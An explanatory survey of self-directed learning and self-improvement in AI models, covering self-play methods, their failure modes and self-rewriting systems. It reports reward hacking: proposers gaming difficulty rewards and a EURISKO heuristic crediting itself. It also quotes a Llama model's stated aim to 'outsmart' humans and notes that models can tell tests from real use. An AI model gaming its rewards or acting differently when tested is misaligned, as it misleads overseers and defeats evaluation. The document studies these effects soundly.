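# Self-Directed Learning, Self-Knowledge and Unforeseen Skills in Advanced AI Systems

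## What the terms mean and how the argument runs

Self-directed learning is learning in which an AI system, rather than a person, decides at least one of these things: what to practise, how to learn it, or whether the learning worked. Self-knowledge is accurate information that a system has and can use about its own abilities, behaviour, inner states or construction. An argument that later writers developed under the name "seed AI" combines the two, and its core goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. According to this argument, a system that knows itself well and directs its own learning should improve faster than one that people train by hand. If it also gets better at improving itself, each round of improvement helps the next, and the system should end up with abilities that its designers did not plan or predict.

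For decades the argument concerned imaginary machines. Parts of it now describe systems that exist, so researchers can check its steps separately.

### How developers build a large model

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text, and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward through connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. A training algorithm sets the weights, rather than a person setting them by hand, and once training ends they determine how the model responds to any input.

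The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts that governments commissioned, divides the work into stages. Pretraining is the first large one. Developers gather an immense body of text and have the model predict, passage by passage, what comes next. The algorithm compares each prediction with the real continuation and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This goes on for billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write this kind of learning in one line:

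$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \; L(f_\theta(x_{in}), x_{tar})$$

Here D is the dataset and x is a sample from it. For text, x_in is a passage and x_tar is the word that follows. The loss L measures how wrong the prediction is, and f_θ is the network with weights θ that makes it. Training is the search for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model now produces attempts of its own, each attempt earns a score (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In symbols, it looks for the way of acting, π, that maximises

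$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where r is the reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward may come from people who compare answers and say which they prefer. For mathematics and programming it more often comes from a verifier, such as a proof checker or a suite of tests, that can mark an answer without a person. A score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a model can learn to raise it without doing the job. Researchers call that reward hacking.

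In the last step, developers turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with a scaffold of ordinary code, prompts and tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a command line. The scaffold gives the model a goal, the model writes the next step, the code carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) separates methods that change an agent's weights from methods that change only its prompts, memory or tools. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn essentially nothing once their makers release them. That is broadly true of the weights, but less true of an agent that saves notes and working code from one task and uses them in the next.

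### Who decides what, how and whether

Before either formula can be used, someone has to choose the data D (or the tasks on which the model will earn its rewards), the procedure that turns errors into new weights, and the loss L or reward r, which defines what counts as success. In ordinary training people make all these choices, which is why Dupoux and colleagues describe learning in present systems as "outsourced" to human experts.

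Liu and van der Schaar divide the work in much the same way (what to learn, how to learn, how to evaluate progress) and ask who does each part in systems that their makers call self-improving. Often the system does less than that label suggests. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, keeps the reasoning that reached the right answer, and trains the model further on it. The model produces its own training text, but people supplied the problems, the method and the answer key, so by the definition above STaR is not self-directed at all. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is more self-directed. It keeps track of what it can already do and picks its next task accordingly, but it always acquires new skills in the same way.

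The opposite division also occurs. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an April 2026 project in which Claude agents worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

| Decision | Ordinary training | Voyager | Claude agents, April 2026 |
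|---|---|---|---|
| What to practise | People pick the data and tasks | The agent picks its next task | People chose the problem |
| How to learn it | People write the training recipe | People fixed the method in advance | The agents designed the experiments |
| Whether it worked | People choose the loss, reward or tests | The agent tracks new skills and items crafted | People wrote the scoring rubric |

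Self-direction therefore has separate parts, and a system can have one without the others. Liu and van der Schaar judge it by who makes the choices that shape learning while the learning is going on. This is their answer to the objection, which they raise, that an agent isn't really deciding anything if a programmer instructed it to plan its own studies. Every agent starts from human work, so a human starting point doesn't rule out self-direction.

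### What a system can know about itself

Self-knowledge can be about a system's abilities, behaviour, inner states or construction, and we can infer little about one kind from evidence about another. A system may have information about its abilities, for instance that it can usually solve algebra problems but usually fails at geometry. Information about its behaviour might include that it tends to agree with users or to skip testing the code it writes. Its inner states are what its network is computing at that moment, and its construction includes its code, training data and weights.

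Introspection is a narrower idea, because a model introspects only if its self-knowledge comes from access to its own internal states. A model that predicts its geometry score correctly because it has read about similar models has self-knowledge without introspection. So does a coding agent that learns about its construction by reading the program its developers used to train it, much as an outside engineer would.

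The objects also affect learning in different ways. Knowledge of abilities helps with choosing what to practise. Liu and van der Schaar give the example of an athlete who takes up a new sport, sees that her endurance is good and her agility poor, and trains accordingly. Knowledge of construction matters for a system that rewrites itself. The extreme case is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, point out that such a machine needs complete self-knowledge, which no neural network has about its own weights. Practical systems try a change and measure the result, which requires far less self-knowledge.

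Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean both monitoring and steering one's own thinking or learning. In the standard account, a lower level does the work, and an upper level receives information about it and sends back corrections. *AI Training Manager* (2026) applies this account directly to machine learning. The lower level is a training run, and the upper level is a supervising program that may correct the run within set bounds. The supervisor is separate from the model being trained, which shows that software can carry out metacognitive functions even if that model has no self-knowledge.

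### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

People who call an ability unforeseen may be making any of three different claims: that nobody tried to produce it, that nobody predicted it, or that nobody noticed it until late.

Some models trained to predict protein structure also have uses outside that training target. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers can adapt them to predict where small molecules will bind or to design new ring-shaped peptides. This need not have surprised anyone, since knowledge that helps predict structure plausibly helps predict binding too.

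Developers can also deliberately pursue an ability and still misjudge how far it will develop, as happened with long software tasks. By Anthropic's account, the best Claude model of early 2025 could complete tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and the length of task that models could manage had until then been doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend by a year would have given tasks of about five hours, but the model of early 2026 managed twelve-hour tasks.

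OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records a case of late notice. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that the company's Astra model might have hacking abilities that its safety rules class as critical. Researchers had already been running experiments on Astra-class models for weeks, and the company then moved the work to more secure environments. This example is mild because the evidence was tentative and came while the model was still inside the company. It would be worse if nobody found an ability before release. The *International AI Safety Report* describes one way this could happen. Models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a test may fail to reveal what a model can do.

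Each claim needs different evidence. Showing that nobody aimed at a skill requires examining the training tasks and rewards. Showing that nobody predicted it requires a forecast made beforehand, and for most skills no such forecast exists. Showing that people noticed it late requires evidence that the model had the skill before anyone found it, which usually comes from running a better test on an older version of the model.

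### The argument as four links

With these terms the argument breaks into four claims, each of which could be false while the others hold.

1. Systems can direct their own learning. The test is to hand over one of the decisions and see whether the system goes on improving, and for how long.
2. Systems can come to know themselves. Here researchers compare what a model reports or predicts about itself with facts that they can establish independently.
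3. That knowledge speeds learning. This calls for a comparison between learners that differ in self-knowledge and in as little else as possible.
4. The faster learning yields skills nobody expected. A surprise alone is not enough, since ordinary training produces surprises too. Self-directed learners would have to produce more of them, or different ones.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, illustrates why the claims should be kept separate. It reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against copies of itself, and its success did not depend on any account of its own strengths and weaknesses. Even without much self-knowledge, a system can evidently learn a lot from experience it generates itself, so anyone who argues that self-knowledge helps has to show what it adds to such practice. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people acquire metacognitive skills,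 holds that language models cannot yet refine their own strategies for judging confidence or catching errors over time without human involvement. If that is right, the link from self-knowledge to faster learning is weak at present, however much models know about themselves.

Recursion is the further claim that the new skills at the end of the chain improve the learning at its beginning. For this to happen, the new skills must include those used in learning, such as choosing useful exercises, designing experiments, writing training code or judging results. Unexpectedly learning to write better sonnets, for example, would not make a model better at training models.

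This distinguishes a system that improves at its task from one that also improves how it learns. AlphaZero became enormously better at its games, but its design and learning method stayed as its programmers had left them. A system that also improved its method would gain more from an hour of training next month than from an hour now. Suppose a system's ability grows by 10% a month. If that rate stays constant, ability doubles every seven months or so. If the rate instead rises in proportion to ability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in theory ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and expect that frictions would slow it long before then in any real system. Improving the method also doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding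 them.

Strictly speaking, recursive self-improvement means that AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one easier to find. Companies use the phrase more loosely. Some apply it to any use of AI feedback in making models, and others only to a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026). The word "self" is also loose, since in practice one model usually helps to build its successor. Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process acts on itself, whether or not any single system does.

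As of December 2026, AI does much of the work of building AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). People at both companies still set the goals and judge the results.

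## Systems that set their own exercises

Since 2025, many research groups have tested the first step in the argument by letting language models, mostly small ones, set their own exercises. The models improve, sometimes more than they would on human-written exercises. How long the gains last depends largely on what checks the answers.

### From board games to Minecraft

In self-play, copies of a system supply its opponents or exercises. Programs learned checkers and backgammon this way decades before large language models. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined self-play with records of human games, and AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started from the rules alone.

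AlphaZero trains by playing complete games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the move probabilities closer to what the search found and the estimate closer to the game's result. The improved network makes later searches better, which gives it better moves to learn from.

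This gives AlphaZero a curriculum that nobody has to write. Its opponent is about as strong as it is, so the games get harder as it improves, and the rules determine the winner without error. Few tasks outside games offer either advantage. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* that the real world is "way messier, way more complicated than the game".

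Voyager plays Minecraft, which has no opponent to set the difficulty, so it prompts GPT-4 to suggest what to try next. The prompt lists what the agent carries, what surrounds it, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 also writes a program that attempts the task, revises the program after errors, and judges whether it worked. Voyager saves successful programs in a library that later programs can call. All of this happens in the scaffold, and GPT-4's weights stay the same.

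STaR does change the model's weights, but people supply its problems and answers. When the model fails a problem, STaR shows it the answer and asks for reasoning that leads there, so even problems the model can't solve unaided yield some training text. The remaining step was to train a model on problems that a model had written. The template came from Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who in 2017 had one agent propose challenges for another to solve, as *SPADE* (2026) recounts.

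### The Absolute Zero Reasoner

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this template to a single language model that both writes and solves coding problems. Every problem is built from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. One of the three is hidden, and the model has to work out the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

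For the first two kinds of exercise, a round of training goes as follows.

1. The model sees a few of its earlier triplets and writes a new program and input, under the instruction to make something different.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the proposal if the program crashes, uses a package on a banned list, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output completes the triplet.
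3. The model tries to solve the exercise, and Python checks the answer. Where the input is hidden, any input that produces the right output counts.
4. The training algorithm rewards the model for both the proposing and the solving, and updates the one set of weights that does both.

The only example that Zhao and colleagues supplied at the start was a program that returns whatever it receives. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. To score a proposal, the system has the solver attempt the problem several times and takes its average success rate, $\bar{r}_{solve}$. The proposer's reward is then

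$$r_{propose} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r}_{solve} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r}_{solve} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r}_{solve} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem gets no reward if the solver always or never gets it right. Among the rest, harder problems get a higher reward. If the solver makes eight independent attempts and succeeds on each with probability p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest when p is about 0.26, which means the solver succeeds roughly one time in four.

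Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The coding version's average score rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best competing model of the same size, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6. Most of the coding version's gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although every exercise had been about code. Code models trained on human-curated coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

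"Zero data" describes only the exercises, since Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2, compared with 4.5 from training on human-curated mathematics problems. Some of the improvement may therefore come from drawing out ability that the stronger models already had, and these tests can't distinguish that from new ability. The Llama version also occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" both machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that such training still needs human oversight.

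### Why difficulty matters

Many of these systems train the solver with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem, gives each attempt a reward R, and computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If all attempts succeed, or all fail, every reward equals the average and every A is zero (in practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model then learns nothing about how to solve the problem, however much computing the attempts used.

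With eight independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

At p = 0.5 this is about 99%. It falls to 83% at p = 0.8, 34% at p = 0.95 and 8% at p = 0.99, and it falls the same way as p approaches zero. A fixed set of exercises therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. When a model succeeds on half its attempts at each problem, it can learn from nearly every problem, but once training has raised the rate to 95%, it learns nothing from about two thirds of the problems in each pass. A proposer that keeps writing harder problems can keep p in the useful range.

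Experiments suggest that the proposer's reward contributes rather little to the benefit. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the average score fell by 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison on the 7B code model. The difficulty reward added 1.9 points in coding, but in mathematics it did no better than training the solver alone (47.7 against 48.0, though the solver-only figure comes from a single run).

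A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter Meta model access to real software projects and had it alternately plant bugs and repair them. To plant a bug, the model must break the code, supply tests that expose the damage, and weaken the existing tests so that they miss it. Automatic checks confirm that tests that used to pass now fail, and that each changed file contributes to the failure. When repairing a bug, the model receives the tests it must satisfy but no written description of the bug.

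The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training it stayed ahead of the same model trained on human-written issues and tests. Rewarding bugs only for passing the automatic checks worked almost as well as using a reward that also depended on their difficulty. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single success rate is too weak and noisy a signal to teach a model what makes a bug hard. Training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs was clearly worse than having the model keep writing new ones. Getting new, valid bugs from the current model throughout training seems to matter more than tuning their difficulty precisely.

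People also shaped the exercises through the instructions they wrote. When told only to introduce a bug, the system made trivial one-line changes. Instructions to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes led to better training.

Difficulty has another weakness as a guide, because two equally hard problems can exercise quite different skills. One remedy is to train a copy of the solver on a batch of proposed problems and measure how much it improves, which is expensive. *CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without the extra training. It computes the direction g in which a proposed problem would push the solver's weights, and the direction g_ref that would improve the solver on a small reference set, and rewards the proposer for the cosine of the angle between them:

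$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{ref} \rangle}{\|g\| \, \|g_{ref}\|}$$

This gained 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics over the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward, although the mathematics scores varied by about as much between runs. The reference set was 32 existing mathematics problems with solutions. It gave the proposer more useful guidance, but people had again chosen the proposer's goal.

### Majority votes in place of an executor

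Python can check a program's output, but most questions have no such checker. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. They made two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with this label, the Challenger's basic reward is

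$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

which is highest when half the answers agree. A penalty lowers the reward for questions whose wording overlaps with others in the batch. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains to match the majority answer. The upper limit removes easy questions, and the lower limit removes many that are ambiguous or have unreliable labels.

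Here p̂ measures agreement, not correctness, so a Solver that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets the same p̂ as one that gives the right answer ten times.

Even so, the method raised scores at first. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, and the average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2. An 8B model from the same family gained about five points in mathematics, and two Llama-based models gained two to three. In the fourth round, the 4B model's mathematics average fell to 46.5. Smaller models peaked sooner, with a 1.7B model peaking after two rounds and a 0.6B model after one.

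### Longer runs

The strongest systems of 2026 try to stop this early decline. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) kept self-play going for 200 rounds in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. It began with a 7B proof-writing model and 3,323 theorems. One copy of the model, the Solver, tries to prove the theorems. For each theorem that the Solver has not yet proved, a second copy, the Conjecturer, writes a simpler, related one, and the Solver makes eight attempts at both. A third copy, the Guide, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score much like the Absolute Zero Reasoner's.

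The system kept proving new theorems throughout the run. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 theorems unproved, and self-play proved almost a tenth of them. Bailey and colleagues estimate from the shape of the learning curve that self-play would eventually prove 7% more theorems than reinforcement learning alone. By the end, the 7B model had also proved more of the theorems than a related 671B model could prove in four attempts at each. The small model had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on these theorems and attempted the ones it struggled to prove well over a thousand times.

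The targets were essential. A Conjecturer that did not see the unproved theorems wrote plenty of suitably difficult problems, but these problems gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. People had also refined the Guide's scoring instructions by looking for flaws in its output during a long trial run.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge together with the Challenger and Solver for writing, advice and other work without a single right answer. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solved sub-problems should also be better than one the Solver writes in a single pass.

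To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the pairs. The Solver's answer won 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21% of comparisons in the first round, so at that point most of these pairs were training the judge to prefer the worse answer, but they later won 70 to 80%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tests. Scores were still rising when the experiment ended after ten rounds. In the same set-up, R-Zero peaked after two rounds, as did *G-Zero* (2026), a method for open-ended tasks that has no judge. However, J-Zero's judge started as an existing 8B model already trained on preference data, so "zero data" is again a loose description.

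*Explorer-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to tasks that take many steps. Its proposer explores a simulated environment, combines several operations into one task, and records checkpoints so that the solver can earn partial credit. With 4B agents, it beat the best earlier self-play method by 18.7 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, a 30B agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% when trained on human-written tasks.

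| Experiment | Base model | What checks answers | Gain | How long gains lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, coding problems | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | Python | 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and maths | Still rising after 200 training steps on tests close to its exercises |
| Huang and colleagues, maths questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority vote | 42.6 to 49.1 on maths | Three rounds, then decline |
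| Wei and colleagues, software bugs | Code World Model, 32B | Test suites | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified | Throughout training |
| Bailey and colleagues, theorems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | Lean | Estimated ceiling 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning | 200 rounds |
| Chu and colleagues, mixed tasks | Qwen3-4B-Base | A judge that also trains | 44.9 to 54.4 on checkable tasks | Ten rounds, the whole experiment |

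The systems in the table cannot be strictly compared, because a round means something different in each experiment. Still, the only system that depends entirely on agreement among its own answers declined soonest.

### Where the loop breaks

A model that learns from answers it has checked itself can improve only if it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this as the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model's answers become, on average, when the model filters them by its own judgement. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, then 73% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them can help. If it accepts 70% of both kinds, the share of right answers stays at 60%.

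The gaps that Song and colleagues measured on school-level mathematics were small and uneven. With one method of checking, the relative gap was −1.6% for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, 7.5% for the 7B model and −6.1% for the 14B model, where a negative number means that filtering made the answers worse. Other methods gave steadier results but mostly smaller gains. Current models are much better at mathematics than these, but the same limit reappears in 2026. When Chu and colleagues froze their judge, the Solver kept pace with the full system for about three rounds and then levelled off. They attribute this to the Solver reaching the limit of what the judge could distinguish. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has extracted the learnable information from its own exercises, further training only distils the model into itself.

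R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as training progressed. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and took GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that measure, the majority vote was right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check against Gemini's answers, accuracy fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds. The method itself causes this decline, because it rewards the Challenger for finding questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

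Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The 0.6B model began to decline after a round in which about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving with 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety or amplified their own biases, but did not test this directly. Results were worse when one model played both roles. Its scores peaked after the first round, and its labels were less accurate throughout. The Absolute Zero Reasoner also uses a single model, but its answers come from Python, so the model's overconfidence can't corrupt them.

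Loss of variety is hard to detect because the exercises may still look different. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a Challenger can avoid such a penalty by drilling the same skill in different words or by repeating question types from earlier rounds. Even this limited penalty helps, since removing it lowered R-Zero's average mathematics score by more than three points.

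Proposers also find ways to earn their reward without writing useful exercises, a form of reward hacking. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, more than 80% of the new theorems eventually ended in long chains of alternatives ("A or B or C"), and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. These problems had suitable success rates but did little to help the Solver with its targets. Even so, the estimated ceiling fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%, not much more than the uncertainty in the estimate. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same drift towards artificial complexity by having the proposer favour a more diverse set of theorems. In *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiments, the proposer was given a reference theorem and learned to copy it. After 75 rounds, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies, until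 a bonus for novelty suppressed the copying.

The Solver can also cause the breakdown. Bailey and colleagues found that, with one common training method, the Solver's answers quickly became almost identical across attempts. Success rates clustered at 0 and 1, where there is nothing to learn, and the Conjecturer stopped receiving useful reward.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates two possible defences against collapse: a filter that decides which proposed tasks enter training, and the reward the model receives for the tasks it trains on. A strict filter kept training stable under every reward tested, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, no reward prevented collapse. Giving the proposer access to the correct answers made collapse faster if the solver still learned from agreement, because clean, consistent tasks made its answers converge more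 quickly on the same wrong one.

These failures resemble model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. If each generation of a model trains on text produced by the previous one, rare content disappears first and the output grows narrower. Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose an expression makes up one in a thousand items, and the next model learns from a thousand samples. The chance that the expression is missing from those samples is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, later generations cannot recover it.

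Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that the damage comes from replacing human data with synthetic data. They found that errors stay bounded if each generation adds synthetic data to the original data and discards nothing. R-Zero offers some support for combining human and synthetic data. A 4B model that trained on its own questions and then on human-labelled ones scored up to 2.4 points higher than one trained only on the human-labelled questions.

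The other reply is that a verifier changes the process. Shumailov's models imitated whatever their predecessors produced, whereas a proof checker or Python interpreter rejects errors and so adds information the model did not have. The 200 rounds in Lean fit this view. But checking for correctness does not by itself preserve variety, as the long chains of alternatives show.

Even with a perfect verifier, a closed loop can learn only so much. Wei and colleagues argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language, but would never discover the knowledge in real software projects that doesn't follow from Python's rules. This is why their system works inside existing projects, and why others have models write questions from documents or, as in *Dr. Zero* (2026), with a search engine.

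*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) tests how far a loop can get without human material. Two networks start from random weights. One writes small programs, and the other learns to predict the data those programs produce. Neither trains on natural data, yet the second network's predictions of natural data improve steadily as self-play gets more computing power. Some patterns in human data are evidently general enough to learn from arbitrary programs. A system still needs an outside source for facts such as the date of a treaty or the boiling point of a new compound.

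## Systems that rewrite their own training data, code or learning rules

Self-play systems generate their own exercises, but people wrote the procedure that turns those exercises into new weights. Other systems change part of that procedure, or the code around the model, which brings them closer to the recursion that the old argument describes.

A system that rewrites itself has two roles, even when one program fills both. The worker does the tasks, and the improver proposes changes to the worker. A higher task score is evidence only about the worker. To test the improver, researchers have to give its old and new versions the same worker and the same budget, then compare what each produces. Few have done this.

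### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on EURISKO, a program that reasoned with heuristics, or rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics and eventually stopped finding anything interesting. EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they acted on, so it could apply one heuristic to another and produce a modified version. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when it contributed to something valuable.

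Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller in 1981. He won, and won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat had weeded out bad ideas between runs and gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory, though people often cite both wins as early examples of machine self-improvement.

He also described a failure. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and at first he couldn't see why. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. It could do this because EURISKO let heuristics edit the record of which ones deserved credit.

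Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, guards against bad changes by demanding proof. In *Goedel Machines* he describes a program that starts with a goal, expressed as a utility U, and a set of axioms about its hardware, its own code and its environment. Part of the program searches for proofs. It may rewrite the code only after proving that

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

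The right-hand side includes any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that the machine should make the change now instead of waiting for a better one, which is why Schmidhuber can show that the rewrites are globally optimal. The machine may also rewrite its proof searcher, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, so it can improve how it finds rewrites.

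This guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so the machine may have to pass over changes that would help. The larger obstacle is proving what a change will do in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that whether a coding agent benefits from a seemingly useful tool, such as one for running tests, depends on how the underlying model was trained and on the tasks it meets. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and nobody knows how to derive the outcome from axioms. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a version of the machine was not feasible until language-model agents appeared, and these mostly rely on testing instead of proof.

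### Training data and weights

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own study notes and then trained it on them. Their method, SEAL, has two nested loops, which work as follows when the model learns facts from a passage of text.

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", which is usually a list of things that follow from the passage.
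2. In the inner loop, ordinary training on these notes produces a trial copy of the model with slightly different weights.
3. The trial copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. In the outer loop, the system compares five self-edits for each passage, picks the one whose trial copy did best, and trains the original model to write notes of that kind.

The model learns the passage in the inner loop and learns how to write useful notes in the outer loop. People supply the passages and the questions used as the verifier.

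Before training on the passage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding notes that the model wrote before any outer-loop training raised the score to 39.7%, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0%. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is evidence that the model got better at improving itself, since the passages and training method stayed the same and only the note-writing changed. The skill also carried over to learning 200 passages at once, where outer-loop training raised the model's score from 41.0% to 43.8%. However, further rounds brought diminishing returns, and prompting the model for longer notes also helped.

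In a second experiment, on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had more control over how it learned. It chose from a menu of ways to transform the examples and set its own learning rate and number of training passes. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before outer-loop training. A human-designed configuration reached 100%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a good configuration could solve them.

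SEAL has two practical weaknesses. As the model learns new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually falls, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that SEAL has no mechanism to prevent. The outer loop is also slow, because judging a single self-edit means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 250 self-edits would take two to three hours if they ran one after another.

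In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, and uses a fixed operation to turn these into new weights.

### Learning rules

The learning rule itself can also change. In reinforcement learning, this rule determines how an agent's experience alters its predictions and behaviour. People derived the standard rules by hand, but in 2025 Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered a better one.

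They trained many game-playing agents at once, alongside a second network that acted as the learning rule. This network received a stretch of an agent's play, including its actions, rewards and predictions, and put out targets for what the agent should have done and predicted. The agent then shifted its weights towards those targets. An outer training process adjusted the second network's own weights, η, to find

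$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta_\eta)\right]$$

where θ_η stands for the weights an agent reaches by learning under rule η, and J is the reward it then earns. The researchers left the meaning of some of the agent's predictions open, so the rule could determine what was worth predicting.

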